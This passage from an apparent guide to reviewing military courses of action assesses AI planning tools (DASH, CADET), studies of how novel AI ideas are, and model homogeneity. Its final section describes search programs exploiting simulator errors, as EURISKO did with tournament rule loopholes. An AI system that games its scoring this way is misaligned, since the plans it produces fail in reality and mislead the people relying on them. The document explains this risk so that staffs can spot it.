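The voyage takes 310 ÷ 9, or 34.4 hours, so after 10 hours of loading the ferries arrive at hour 44.4. The port's two berths can unload two ferries every four hours. The port needs only ten of the twelve loads, and those are ashore by hour 64.4, which leaves a margin of 7.6 hours before the deadline. Unloading all twelve ferries takes until hour 68.4, 3.6 hours before the deadline.

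With one berth, unloading takes 48 hours and the operation ends at hour 92.4. By hour 72, only six ferries have finished unloading, and the port has 240 tonnes. The seventh ferry needs another 27 minutes. Even if the staff counts the part of its cargo already on the quay, the total is only about 275 tonnes.

| Case | 400 tonnes ashore at hour | All ferries unloaded at hour | Tonnes from fully unloaded ferries at hour 72 |
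|---|---|---|---|
| Two berths, as proposed | 64.4 | 68.4 | 480 |
| One berth | 84.4 | 92.4 | 240 |
| Two berths, 6 hours to unload each ferry | 74.4 | 80.4 | 320 |
| Two berths, ferries average 7 knots | 74.3 | 78.3 | 320 |

The night run can deliver 400 tonnes on time if both berths work and the other figures are right. It could still do so if the speed fell to 7.4 knots or if unloading took 5.5 hours per ferry. But a reviewer who varied one figure at a time would miss that smaller changes to both can make the cargo late. At 8 knots and with 5 hours of unloading per ferry, the last of the 400 tonnes would come ashore too late, at hour 73.8, although either change alone would leave it on time.

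The same 7.6-hour margin must also cover delays that the option leaves out. The timetable begins with twelve crewed ferries at the loading quay at hour zero, and it allows no time for one ferry to leave a berth and the next to tie up. Half an hour for each change would use two hours of the margin, and finding crews could easily take the rest.

Reviewers can also use the calculation to improve the option. If all twelve ferries arrive together, the last two wait 20 hours for a berth, off a port that the enemy is trying to isolate. If six ferries instead load ten hours after the first six, they arrive at hour 54.4, before the first group has finished unloading, so the operation still ends at hour 68.4. Total waiting time falls from 120 ferry-hours to 60. NATO expects staffs to adjust options as well as reject them, but reviewers who only pass or fail an option would never find this improvement.

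The ferries would need to average nearly 26 knots, almost three times their speed, to make the whole voyage in a twelve-hour night. The staff could time the departure so that the ferries make the final approach in darkness, but if loading doesn't end at the right hour, waiting for dusk uses up the margin too. Unloading would continue through the following day in any case. Any estimate of losses that relied on darkness is therefore too low, which also affects the acceptability test.

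### Ten options in eight seconds

A machine planner could do all of these calculations if it had the right data and its designers had included the right factors. The US Air Force has tested such tools in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments that began in 2025. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did.

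DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, posed a narrower problem than the port. Operators had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools for them. In the final demonstrations, crews with the tools competed against crews without them.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools generated ten COAs in "roughly eight seconds", while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That makes the tools about 400 times faster per option. But Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the series, told reporters in September that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable".

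The errors were subtle. In the general's example, which The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes more fully, a tool matched a weapon to a target without accounting for the effect of cloudy weather on the weapon's infrared sensor. Each part of such an option can look right by itself. The weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it and the target is within range. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know how the sensor works and check the forecast. The general blamed the short development time, which left no room for "all the checks and balances", and expected later versions to include such factors.

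The Air Force's official account was more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The tools took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

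Both accounts can be true. If people also made many mistakes, a tool could match their accuracy and still produce options that wouldn't work. Henley gives no error rate for people, so outsiders can't check this. The figures for quantity are harder to reconcile, because ten options is just over three times as many as three, not 30 times. The general and the release may have been describing different measurements.

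Equal accuracy also leaves many more invalid options at this scale. A tool that is right 70% of the time would include about 1,800 invalid options among 6,000, and one that is right 90% of the time would still include 600. The effect of that volume on the people checking the options is a separate problem.

The algorithm needed one change, which is encouraging for developers because they can correct many options at once. But one missing factor can also spoil many options in the same way, while people tend to make more varied mistakes. If a tool ignores cloud cover, comparing its options with one another won't reveal the error if they all contain it. A reviewer who finds such a mistake should check the whole batch for it before reading further.

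### 97% against 48%

DASH-3, held in September 2025, came closer to ordinary planning. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and an Air Force team on problems that crossed land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The problems ranged from familiar ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after an attack, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

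Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners' options. This was the trial in which the tools took under a minute and the planners about 19 minutes. The organisers monitored the tools for hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, and saw none.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. But the company with the 97% tool had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text so that its software could use them. The published time of under a minute doesn't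 appear to include this preparation.

Preparing the data could matter as much as the planning. Suppose one report lists two berths at the port and another lists one. Whoever cleans up the spreadsheet has to enter a single number. If that number is wrong, the plan may not work at the real port, even though the tool planned correctly from the data it had. A staff that wants to repeat the 97% result needs somebody to prepare its data, and the reviewer needs to see what that person changed.

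The conditions were also hard for the human participants. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants used unclassified substitutes for their normal systems and data. Ohlund's team deliberately put them under time pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, whereas "the computer does not forget," as Ohlund said. A headquarters in a crisis may be just as stressful, so the result is still relevant. But 48% is a poor estimate of what an experienced staff achieves on a familiar problem with its own tools.

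The comparison is also between the best AI tool and human teams as a whole. The Air Force didn't publish scores for the other tools or for the best human team. If the other tools scored much lower, a headquarters that bought one of them would get results far below 97%.

The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. DASH-3 therefore gives little reason to think that the tools had overcome the kind of error the general described after DASH-2.

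First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions". Nguyen was describing how finished those options were, whereas the 97% is the share of options that passed, and a viable option can still need an experienced planner to complete it. Nguyen began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools more as a starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

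The most important missing information is how the judges decided that an option was viable. Richards and Arrington take "viable" to mean essentially that the plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is a sensible reading but their own. The Air Force's published account leaves out who the judges were, how many options they rated, whether they knew which ones came from a machine, how often they agreed, and whether a small error counted the same as a fatal one. If they checked mainly fuel, timing and range, the 97% would show that software is good at arithmetic, which is useful but unsurprising. The result would be far more impressive if they also judged whether the tactics made sense against an enemy.

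### Two Army experiments around 2002

The US Army tested similar tools more than 20 years earlier and published more about its methods. Its two experiments used CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool. An officer gave CADET a sketch and a short statement of a COA with 2 to 20 main tasks. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET expanded these into a schedule of up to 500 actions, with routes, timings, supply consumption, likely losses and enemy reactions. Because the officer supplied the COA, the experiments tested only the detailed planning that came after it.

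Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, describe a three-day trial at Fort Leavenworth of ICCES, a larger system built around CADET. Eight officers, majors and lieutenant colonels, spent half a day learning the software and then split into two groups of four. One group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used ICCES. On the next day they swapped roles and planned a similar operation. Each group had to produce three COAs and a detailed schedule for the best one. (A later account gives two teams of eight, but the 2002 paper is closer to the event.)

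The computer-assisted work was much faster, and the plans led to roughly the same estimates of losses and time to complete the mission. The study had no independent judges or scores, and Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical validity. They found no sign that the software made plans more predictable, but no opponent tried to predict them.

Officers changed only 10–15% of the entries in the machine's schedule, which Rasch and colleagues took as agreement with the rest. But the officers had trouble understanding the schedule because it was so large and detailed, so they may not have properly checked some of the entries they left alone.

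*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes the other experiment, which did have judges. The researchers took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the schedules that human staffs had written for them. CADET then produced a schedule for each attack, and a retired officer corrected at most 2–3% of the entries. Each schedule appeared in two styles with the same essential content. The researchers made a machine-like version of each human schedule, with standard terms and correct spelling, and a human-looking version of each CADET schedule, with spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations.

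Nine officers, most of them colonels or lieutenant colonels, graded four schedules each without knowing who or what had produced them. No officer saw the same attack twice. The officers gave each schedule one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, another for completeness, and a third for how it compared with ordinary Army work. The instructions defined a grade of 5 as typical quality.

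CADET's schedules received an average grade of 4.2 and the human staffs' schedules 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Each human schedule took an estimated 16 person-hours, based on similar exercises, while each CADET schedule took 0.4, not counting the time to enter the sketch and statement. Kott and colleagues conclude that the tool saved time without loss of quality. The time saving is convincing despite the estimate, but the claim about quality is weaker because 36 gradings with such a wide spread could easily miss a real difference of a point in either direction. The judges also graded the schedules only on paper, since nobody carried them out.

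The effect of style deserves more attention than it received. Kott and colleagues report no bias against schedules that looked computer-made, but their averages imply that the human schedules scored 3.9 in their original style and about 5 after the researchers tidied them. The averages also imply that CADET's schedules scored 4.4 in their own neat style and about 4 after the researchers added mistakes. With only about nine gradings behind each average, chance could explain both gaps, but in both cases the tidier version of the same plan got the higher grade.

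## Checking whether an option is new

Once a staff knows whether the night run is feasible, it can check whether anyone has done it before. This takes four steps:

1. State the record against which the option would count as new.
2. Strip the option to its mechanism, meaning what it does to the opponent and why that should work.
3. Search doctrine, past plans and military history for that mechanism.
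4. Have judges who don't know the author rate novelty and value separately.

The search comes before the rating because judges who haven't seen its results can only report whether an option is new to them.

### Stating the record and the mechanism

For the port, the record might be current alliance doctrine on sea supply, the headquarters' own plans and exercise reports since 2010, and published histories of besieged ports and islands since 1860. Listing these sources also shows what the search will miss, such as other headquarters' classified plans. If the search finds no precedent, the reviewer can tell the commander exactly which sources it covered.

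The mechanism takes more thought, because options often leave it out. The night run lists ships, hours and berths, but not how any of them affects the enemy. Darkness might stop the enemy from finding the ferries, the enemy might hold its fire because they are civilian vessels, or twelve ships might be more than it can sink in the time available. The voyage is far too long for darkness to cover it, and the enemy's restraint is only an assumption. That leaves numbers, which is also a weak mechanism because the force can tolerate losing only two ferries.

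A reviewer who searches for the option's own words can miss an old method under a new name. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes an AI-written research proposal built around a "resonance graph". A published paper called the same thing a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the other parts of the proposed method also matched that paper one by one. The researchers who wrote the published paper confirmed the match.

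Comparing an option with a precedent part by part also helps. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that splits a claim of novelty into the problem, the core mechanism, the key insight and the field of application, and checks each part against earlier work. They evaluated the larger system around the tool only with AI judges, so its accuracy is uncertain, but an officer can divide an option the same way on paper.

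### Finding the precedent

Gupta and Pruthi's main experiment shows how much a determined search can turn up. They gave 50 AI-written research proposals and papers to 13 experts, told them to assume that the work was copied, and asked them to find the source. The experts used a five-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier works part by part |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier works |
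| 3 | The method resembles earlier work, but without an exact match |
| 2 | The resemblance is slight |
| 1 | The method is completely new |

Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who had produced the supposed sources. After the replies, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still scored 4 or 5. Another six had scores that high, but nobody could confirm them. Including those six would bring the total to 36%. The experts judged only two of the 50 completely new.

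People who expect copying will tend to find it, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the source lowered the score by two points or more. The experts didn't examine human proposals this way, so the study can't show that AI copies more than researchers do. It does show that many documents that look original have a close precedent an expert can find. A staff can use the study's last step by calling the officer who wrote the old plan and asking whether the new one is really the same.

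Software was much better at recognising a precedent than at finding one. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Two language models each spotted the copying 89% of the time when given a proposal and its source together, but succeeded in 51% and 69% of cases when they had to find the source through an academic search engine. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, were each tested on 36 of the proposals and caught none.

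Newer search tools may do better, but military records are harder to search than research papers. Exercise reports are kept on separate classified networks, often filed under an operation's name, and many rejected schemes were never written down. A staff should therefore ask people as well as search databases, starting with a historian and the longest-serving logistics officers. A language model can also suggest precedents, but someone should check each one. The model will probably offer famous cases. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models for citations, they mostly got a few well-known papers.

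The famous precedents for the ferries are Dunkirk and Guadalcanal. Between 26 May and 4 June 1940, the British evacuated more than 338,000 Allied soldiers from Dunkirk in naval ships, passenger ferries and hundreds of smaller craft. At Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, American aircraft controlled the surrounding waters by day from August 1942, so Japanese destroyers brought in troops and supplies at night and left before dawn.

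| | Night run | Dunkirk | Guadalcanal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Bring 400 tonnes into a cut-off port | Take an army out of a cut-off port | Supply troops on an island |
| Mechanism | Use more hulls than the enemy can sink in time | The same, with hundreds of vessels | Arrive and leave while enemy aircraft can't find the ships |
| What it depends on | Losing no more than two ferries | Air cover and a short crossing | Speed |
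| Vessels | 12 ferries at 9 knots | Warships, ferries and small craft | Destroyers at around 30 knots |

Dunkirk is the closer precedent. It also involved civilian ferries, a cut-off port and a reliance on numbers, and the British switched to night sailings after heavy daylight losses on 1 June. The night run isn't novel compared with published military history, and it would score about a 4 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale because it combines known methods.

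The differences from Dunkirk matter more to the commander than the score. The shortest route from Dunkirk to Dover was about 39 nautical miles, an eighth of the ferries' voyage, so ships could make several trips. Even so, more than 200 vessels sank. Soldiers could board from a breakwater and from the beaches, whereas 400 tonnes of supplies need working berths. Dunkirk is therefore poor evidence that the port can be supplied in the same way.

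The ferry night run shares a name with Japan's destroyer runs to Guadalcanal but would work differently. A destroyer could be out of reach of most aircraft by morning, but a ferry at 9 knots is too slow for that. In November 1942 Japan also sent eleven slower transports, with a destroyer escort that the ferries would lack. American attacks sank or disabled seven of the transports on the way. The other four ran aground on the island, where the Americans destroyed them with most of their cargo.

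The best reason to search for precedents, even when nobody cares whether an option is new, is that they can expose doubtful assumptions in the feasibility calculation. Here the calculation allowed for slow unloading and slow sailing but assumed that every ferry would arrive. In the November convoy, most of the ships did not arrive.

### Rating novelty without knowing the author

The search will find only partial matches for some options, and people must then judge how new those options are. The best model for this is an experiment on research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each about prompting language models. They matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic, generated by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A third set contained 49 AI ideas that one of the experimenters had picked by hand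 from the system's output.

Seventy-nine expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each idea. Si and colleagues hid the source by having a language model rewrite every idea in one style, and one of them checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. A staff has good reason to do the same, because the Army officers who graded CADET's schedules gave the tidier versions higher marks.

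| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The reviewers rated the AI ideas 0.8 points more novel, a little under half a standard deviation. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it held whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The small difference in feasibility could be due to chance.

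The experiment compared a machine's selected output with experts' ordinary ideas rather than their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea around the top 43% of their past ideas. This comparison is fair for a staff, which also has to produce options on demand. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have made them look more developed.

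In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with novelty (0.73, where 1 is a perfect match) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A panel that gives a single grade would therefore reward unusual options whether or not they could work. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When the study used half of them to sort the best quarter of ideas from the worst, the other half agreed 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One officer's opinion that an option is "highly original" is very weak evidence, so a staff needs several judges and should report how much they disagreed.

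A blind panel can't replace the search. Si and colleagues published four of their AI ideas as examples, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts later scored one of them 5 and another 4. The earlier reviewers were experts in the same field, but their task was to score novelty, not to look for a source. Judges should have the Dunkirk and Guadalcanal comparison in front of them when they score the night run.

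For the port, an officer outside the planning team could rewrite both options in one format and remove the phrase "night run". The judges would then score how far each option departs from the precedents and, on a separate sheet, how much it would help the port. The reviewers in the research study took about half an hour per idea, so three judges and two options would take about three hours of work in total.

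### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A panel rates only the description of an idea, which may overstate what the idea would achieve. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how much this matters by having researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the earlier study. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI system. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing the source of each idea, scored the results.

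| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by about one point for novelty and almost two for effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores barely changed on either. The AI ideas finished slightly behind on every measure, but that difference could be chance when the analysis counts each idea once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger.

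Novelty scores dropped even though the methods had not changed, so part of the original score must have come from something else, such as an ambitious experiment that nobody could afford. One AI idea was to recruit native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer called that a weakness. Six AI ideas lost their human evaluation in this way, and no human ideas did, but leaving those six out did not remove the gap.

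Si and colleagues found a broader cause in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed success, saying the work would be exciting if the experiments turned out well. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and noticed weak comparisons, high costs and methods that barely beat a simple alternative.

An officer who likes the night run "if the ferries get through" is making the same assumption. A staff can't carry out every option before choosing one, but it can do the calculations, step through the enemy's reactions, and then ask the judges to score the options again. A large fall in an option's score suggests that the judges were first rewarding its description.

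### Business ideas gave the opposite result

Si and colleagues' first study found AI ideas more novel than human ones, but *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse for business ideas about reusing materials and reducing waste. The experiment compared entries from an open contest, which drew 125 people from many industries, with human–AI solutions that a researcher produced using GPT-4. Three hundred evaluators each rated 13 solutions from a pool of 234. They rated the human solutions more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries, but rated the human–AI solutions higher for strategic viability, financial and environmental value, and overall quality.

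On a five-point scale, the AI solutions scored slightly lower than the human ones on novelty (by 0.14 points) and slightly higher on quality (by 0.10 points), according to a summary of the study, Business Data Solutions' *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026). If a commander wants one surprising option, the most original entries matter more, and the human crowd kept an advantage among those. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes one of the crowd's stranger ideas, which was to make interlocking, Lego-like bricks from foundry dust and waste plastic.

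The researcher prompted GPT-4 in two ways. Separate sessions each produced one solution from the same prompt, while a single session produced solutions one after another, with an instruction each time to tackle a different problem in a different way. According to Business Data Solutions' figures, the separate sessions scored 0.22 points below the crowd on novelty. The single session scored only 0.06 below, a gap that could be chance, and it beat the crowd on quality. A staff that wants varied options should therefore show the planner its earlier ones and ask for something different, which only requires a change to the prompt.

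The two results don't really conflict, because the experiments differed in so many ways. Si and colleagues compared AI with specialists writing to order, while the other experiment compared it with an open crowd that anyone with an unusual idea could join. Si and colleagues' system also read earlier papers and generated thousands of candidate ideas before choosing among them. Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so neither shows how inventive a current model is.

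The numbers from these experiments don't transfer to military planning either. No opponent tried to defeat the research projects or the businesses, and researchers value novelty for its own sake, while a commander under a 72-hour deadline does not. The reviewers' weaknesses probably do carry over, because in all these experiments capable people read a written proposal and had to imagine the result, just as officers do when they read COAs. Experts missed close precedents when nobody told them to look, they disagreed about which ideas were good, and their scores fell when real results replaced imagined ones.

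### Many options, few ideas

A machine planner's output can also look more varied than it is. Si and colleagues had an AI system generate 4,000 ideas per topic, giving it the titles it had already used. After they removed any idea too similar to an earlier one, about 200 per topic remained. The share of new ideas kept falling as the system generated more, so continuing would have added little.

Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models wrote a metaphor about time, most of them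 compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this kind of measurement will always make answers to the same request look alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. The same problem may affect Si and colleagues' count of 200 distinct ideas, which also depends on a similarity cut-off of 0.8, although they measured similarity with a different tool and chose the cut-off after looking at examples.

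The river result holds up despite this objection. Schaeffer and colleagues put the request about time to 15 newer models and read the answers for content, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so this figure overstates the general problem. For a comparison with people, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in structure.

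A single user may not notice that a model repeats its ideas across sessions. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of new fitness products. A list of ten from one session looks inventive, but across a hundred fresh sessions the same needs and types of product keep coming back. A commander who sees three options from one run may miss the same kind of repetition.

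Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures and found that each model's answers had become more repetitive. Answers from different models had grown further apart in detailed content and wording, but still tended to say similar things. Better prompts partly help. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the variety of answers through prompting alone, but *IDEAFix* (2026) found that even with prompts that made single ideas more novel, models from different companies still proposed similar solutions.

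For the port, this means that agreement between models is weak evidence for an option. If three models all propose ferries, the staff can't count that as three independent opinions, because ferries may be the answer most models give to resupply problems. But agreement does help a reviewer judge how easy an idea is to reach. The reviewer can give the bare problem to several models, a few times each, and count how often they propose ferries. If most of the answers include ferries, an enemy staff with similar software can think of them too.

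### Whether AI can judge novelty

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a staff shouldn't rely on a model's assessment alone to decide which options are new, even when it has hundreds to sort.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges of novelty. Each pair of ideas included one from a research paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. The other came either from a paper whose reviewers had disputed its originality or from an older model's single attempt at generating an idea. The judge had to pick the more novel one. They then changed one thing at a time in the instructions.

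The largest swing came from one model and one seemingly harmless change to the prompt. One version said that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another just asked which idea was novel. With the second version, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a generated idea, and its accuracy on them fell by 52.6 points, to below 50%. When Sternlicht and colleagues had models compare the output of two idea-generating systems, which is closer to sorting a staff's options, changing the prompt still reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

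No single remedy worked for every judge. Giving the judges related papers helped some models but not others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then decided it wasn't after seeing a separate paper on each concept. More reasoning time made little difference. A newer model with unlimited web search scored 11 points below the best of the simpler judges and cost ten times as much.

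Claude Opus 4.6 did well when judging ideas one at a time, scoring 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed novelty and false claims of it. The test set was fairly easy, though. It paired some of the conference's best papers with quick machine ideas, which Sternlicht and colleagues assumed were less novel. A computer science professor checked 30 of the pairs and agreed with that assumption every time. But the same change helped some judges and harmed others, so a staff can't know in advance whether its own model and prompt will judge novelty well.

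*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) shows why a bad verdict may be hard to spot. It introduces RINoBench, a test built from 1,381 research ideas that conference reviewers had rated for novelty. Seven models received each idea with a list of related papers and a five-point scale, and gave a score with reasons. No model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, "not novel". They mostly chose 3 or 4, and so found at least some novelty in almost everything.

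The models gave good reasons for their scores. They raised most of the points that the human reviewers had raised, added others, and seldom invented anything. The explanations from GPT-5, which had the best scores, included about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. So a model can list most of what an idea borrows from earlier work and still give it a 3. Only 15 of the 277 test ideas belonged in the lowest category, so the complete failure there is less striking than it sounds. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model. Schopf and Färber also found that the scores were off by only about one point on average, but one point separates "marginally novel" from "somewhat novel", and a commander might well treat those differently.

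An officer who reads a well-argued explanation is likely to accept the score below it, so it is safer to ask the model only for a comparison. Given the night run and an account of Dunkirk, a model can list what they share and where they differ. Older models reached 89% on a similar task. An officer can check the list against the history and then decide how new the option is. If a staff has so many options that it must use a model to sort them, it should word the question in at least two ways and send every option that gets conflicting answers to a person.

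### When novelty matters

A plan doesn't have to be new to be good, so novelty should never become a sixth screening test. Rating an option's novelty is worth the effort only when something depends on the answer, which isn't the case for many routine tasks.

Novelty matters mainly because it can surprise the enemy. An enemy that has never met a method may have no drill, sensor or weapon ready for it, though the value of that surprise depends on how quickly the enemy can react. For surprise, the method has to be new to the enemy, so the reviewer should search what the enemy has published, practised and faced in recent wars, as far as intelligence allows.

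Novelty also matters when it is the reason for taking a risk. If the staff recommends ferries over warships to the commander because the enemy "won't have seen this before", finding Dunkirk in the search weakens that argument. Dunkirk is one of the best-known operations of the Second World War, and any naval staff will have studied it. The ferries' timing or route could still surprise the enemy, but the staff would have to support that with evidence of what the enemy is watching.

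Novelty affects how much checking an option needs. A search that finds no precedent is a reason to recheck the assumptions and to ask whether earlier planners had the idea and dropped it. The ferry option is easier to check because the staff can compare it with an earlier convoy of slow ships that sailed towards an enemy with aircraft, and ask what would be different this time.

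## Options found by search inside a simulation

A search planner can produce an option with no precedent because the option works only in the simulation. Suppose a simulator counts a port's cargo as delivered when the ship enters the harbour, even if nobody unloads it. A search that tries thousands of combinations will soon favour ships too big for the berths, since they carry more and the simulator doesn't penalise their size. A historian would find no record of anyone supplying a port with ships that couldn't unload there, so the option would be new, but it would bring no cargo ashore.

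The program needs no information about an error in the simulation to exploit it. It keeps whatever raises the score, and exploiting an error can raise the score more easily than good tactics can.

### EURISKO's two fleets

The best-known case comes from a games tournament in 1981. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, had written EURISKO, a program that invented and tested its own rules of thumb. Lenat used it to enter Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Fleet design decided most battles, because the rules left little room for tactics.

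Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III* describes how EURISKO searched. The program started with a sensible fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. It changed the design, simulated a battle between the new fleet and the old one, and drew general rules from the differences between winner and loser to guide the next changes. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) puts the total at about 10,000 battles. Each morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded promising ones. He later gave the program 40% of the credit for the win.

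EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Seventy-five of them were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile launchers. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships, which the game's designers had also found to be best in their own computer model. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships and the enemy lost 19 over four exchanges of fire, which left 46 against one. Lenat won the tournament without having played the game before, and most opponents resigned within two rounds of fire.

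Much of this success depended on quirks in the rules. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), an organiser's list of proposed changes, covers several of them.

| Rule in the 1981 game | How a fleet could use it | What the rule ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles weighed nothing and launchers never ran out | Replace a few big guns with many small launchers | Ammunition takes up space and runs out |
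| A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten | Put 101 people on a ship that needs 99, so that the first hit leaves 100 | Casualties don't stop at round numbers |
| A ship's only weapon of one type weakened in steps instead of being destroyed | Carry a single laser just to absorb hits | Damage to a laser doesn't protect the missiles beside it |
| Damaged ships could withdraw, repair quickly and return | Leave one tiny, almost unhittable ship in the line while the others recover | Repairs take time that a fleet in battle doesn't have |

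The program found the tiny ship by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of a losing fleet. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that such a ship could hold the line until all the others were back in action. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

For 1982, the organisers banned repairs and changed other rules. EURISKO's new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. In a companion paper, Lenat adds that one type of ship sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

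The contrast between the two fleets is the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about real ones from either. If heavy armour had won because of something true about warships, unarmoured ships wouldn't have won a year later under new tournament rules. Lenat himself described the discoveries as "unrealistic loopholes" with little application to naval design.

Most of the story comes from Lenat. Housman confirms the weightless missiles, the unhittable ships, the trick with single weapons and the rapid repairs, but the crew of 101 and the ship that sank itself rest on Lenat's account. The 1981 fleet was also less unusual than its reputation suggests, since the runner-up's fleet was similar, though less extreme. Experienced players jeered at both of EURISKO's fleets and misjudged how the fleets would do in the game. An expert's ridicule is therefore poor evidence that an option found by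 search will fail, at least when the expert hasn't identified the rule that the option relies on.

### Move 37 in a complete simulation

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that also improved by playing simulated games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* says the program's most famous move, move 37 of the second game, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes this figure as AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human would play the move. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Two games later, Lee's equally improbable move 78 helped him win his only game of the match.

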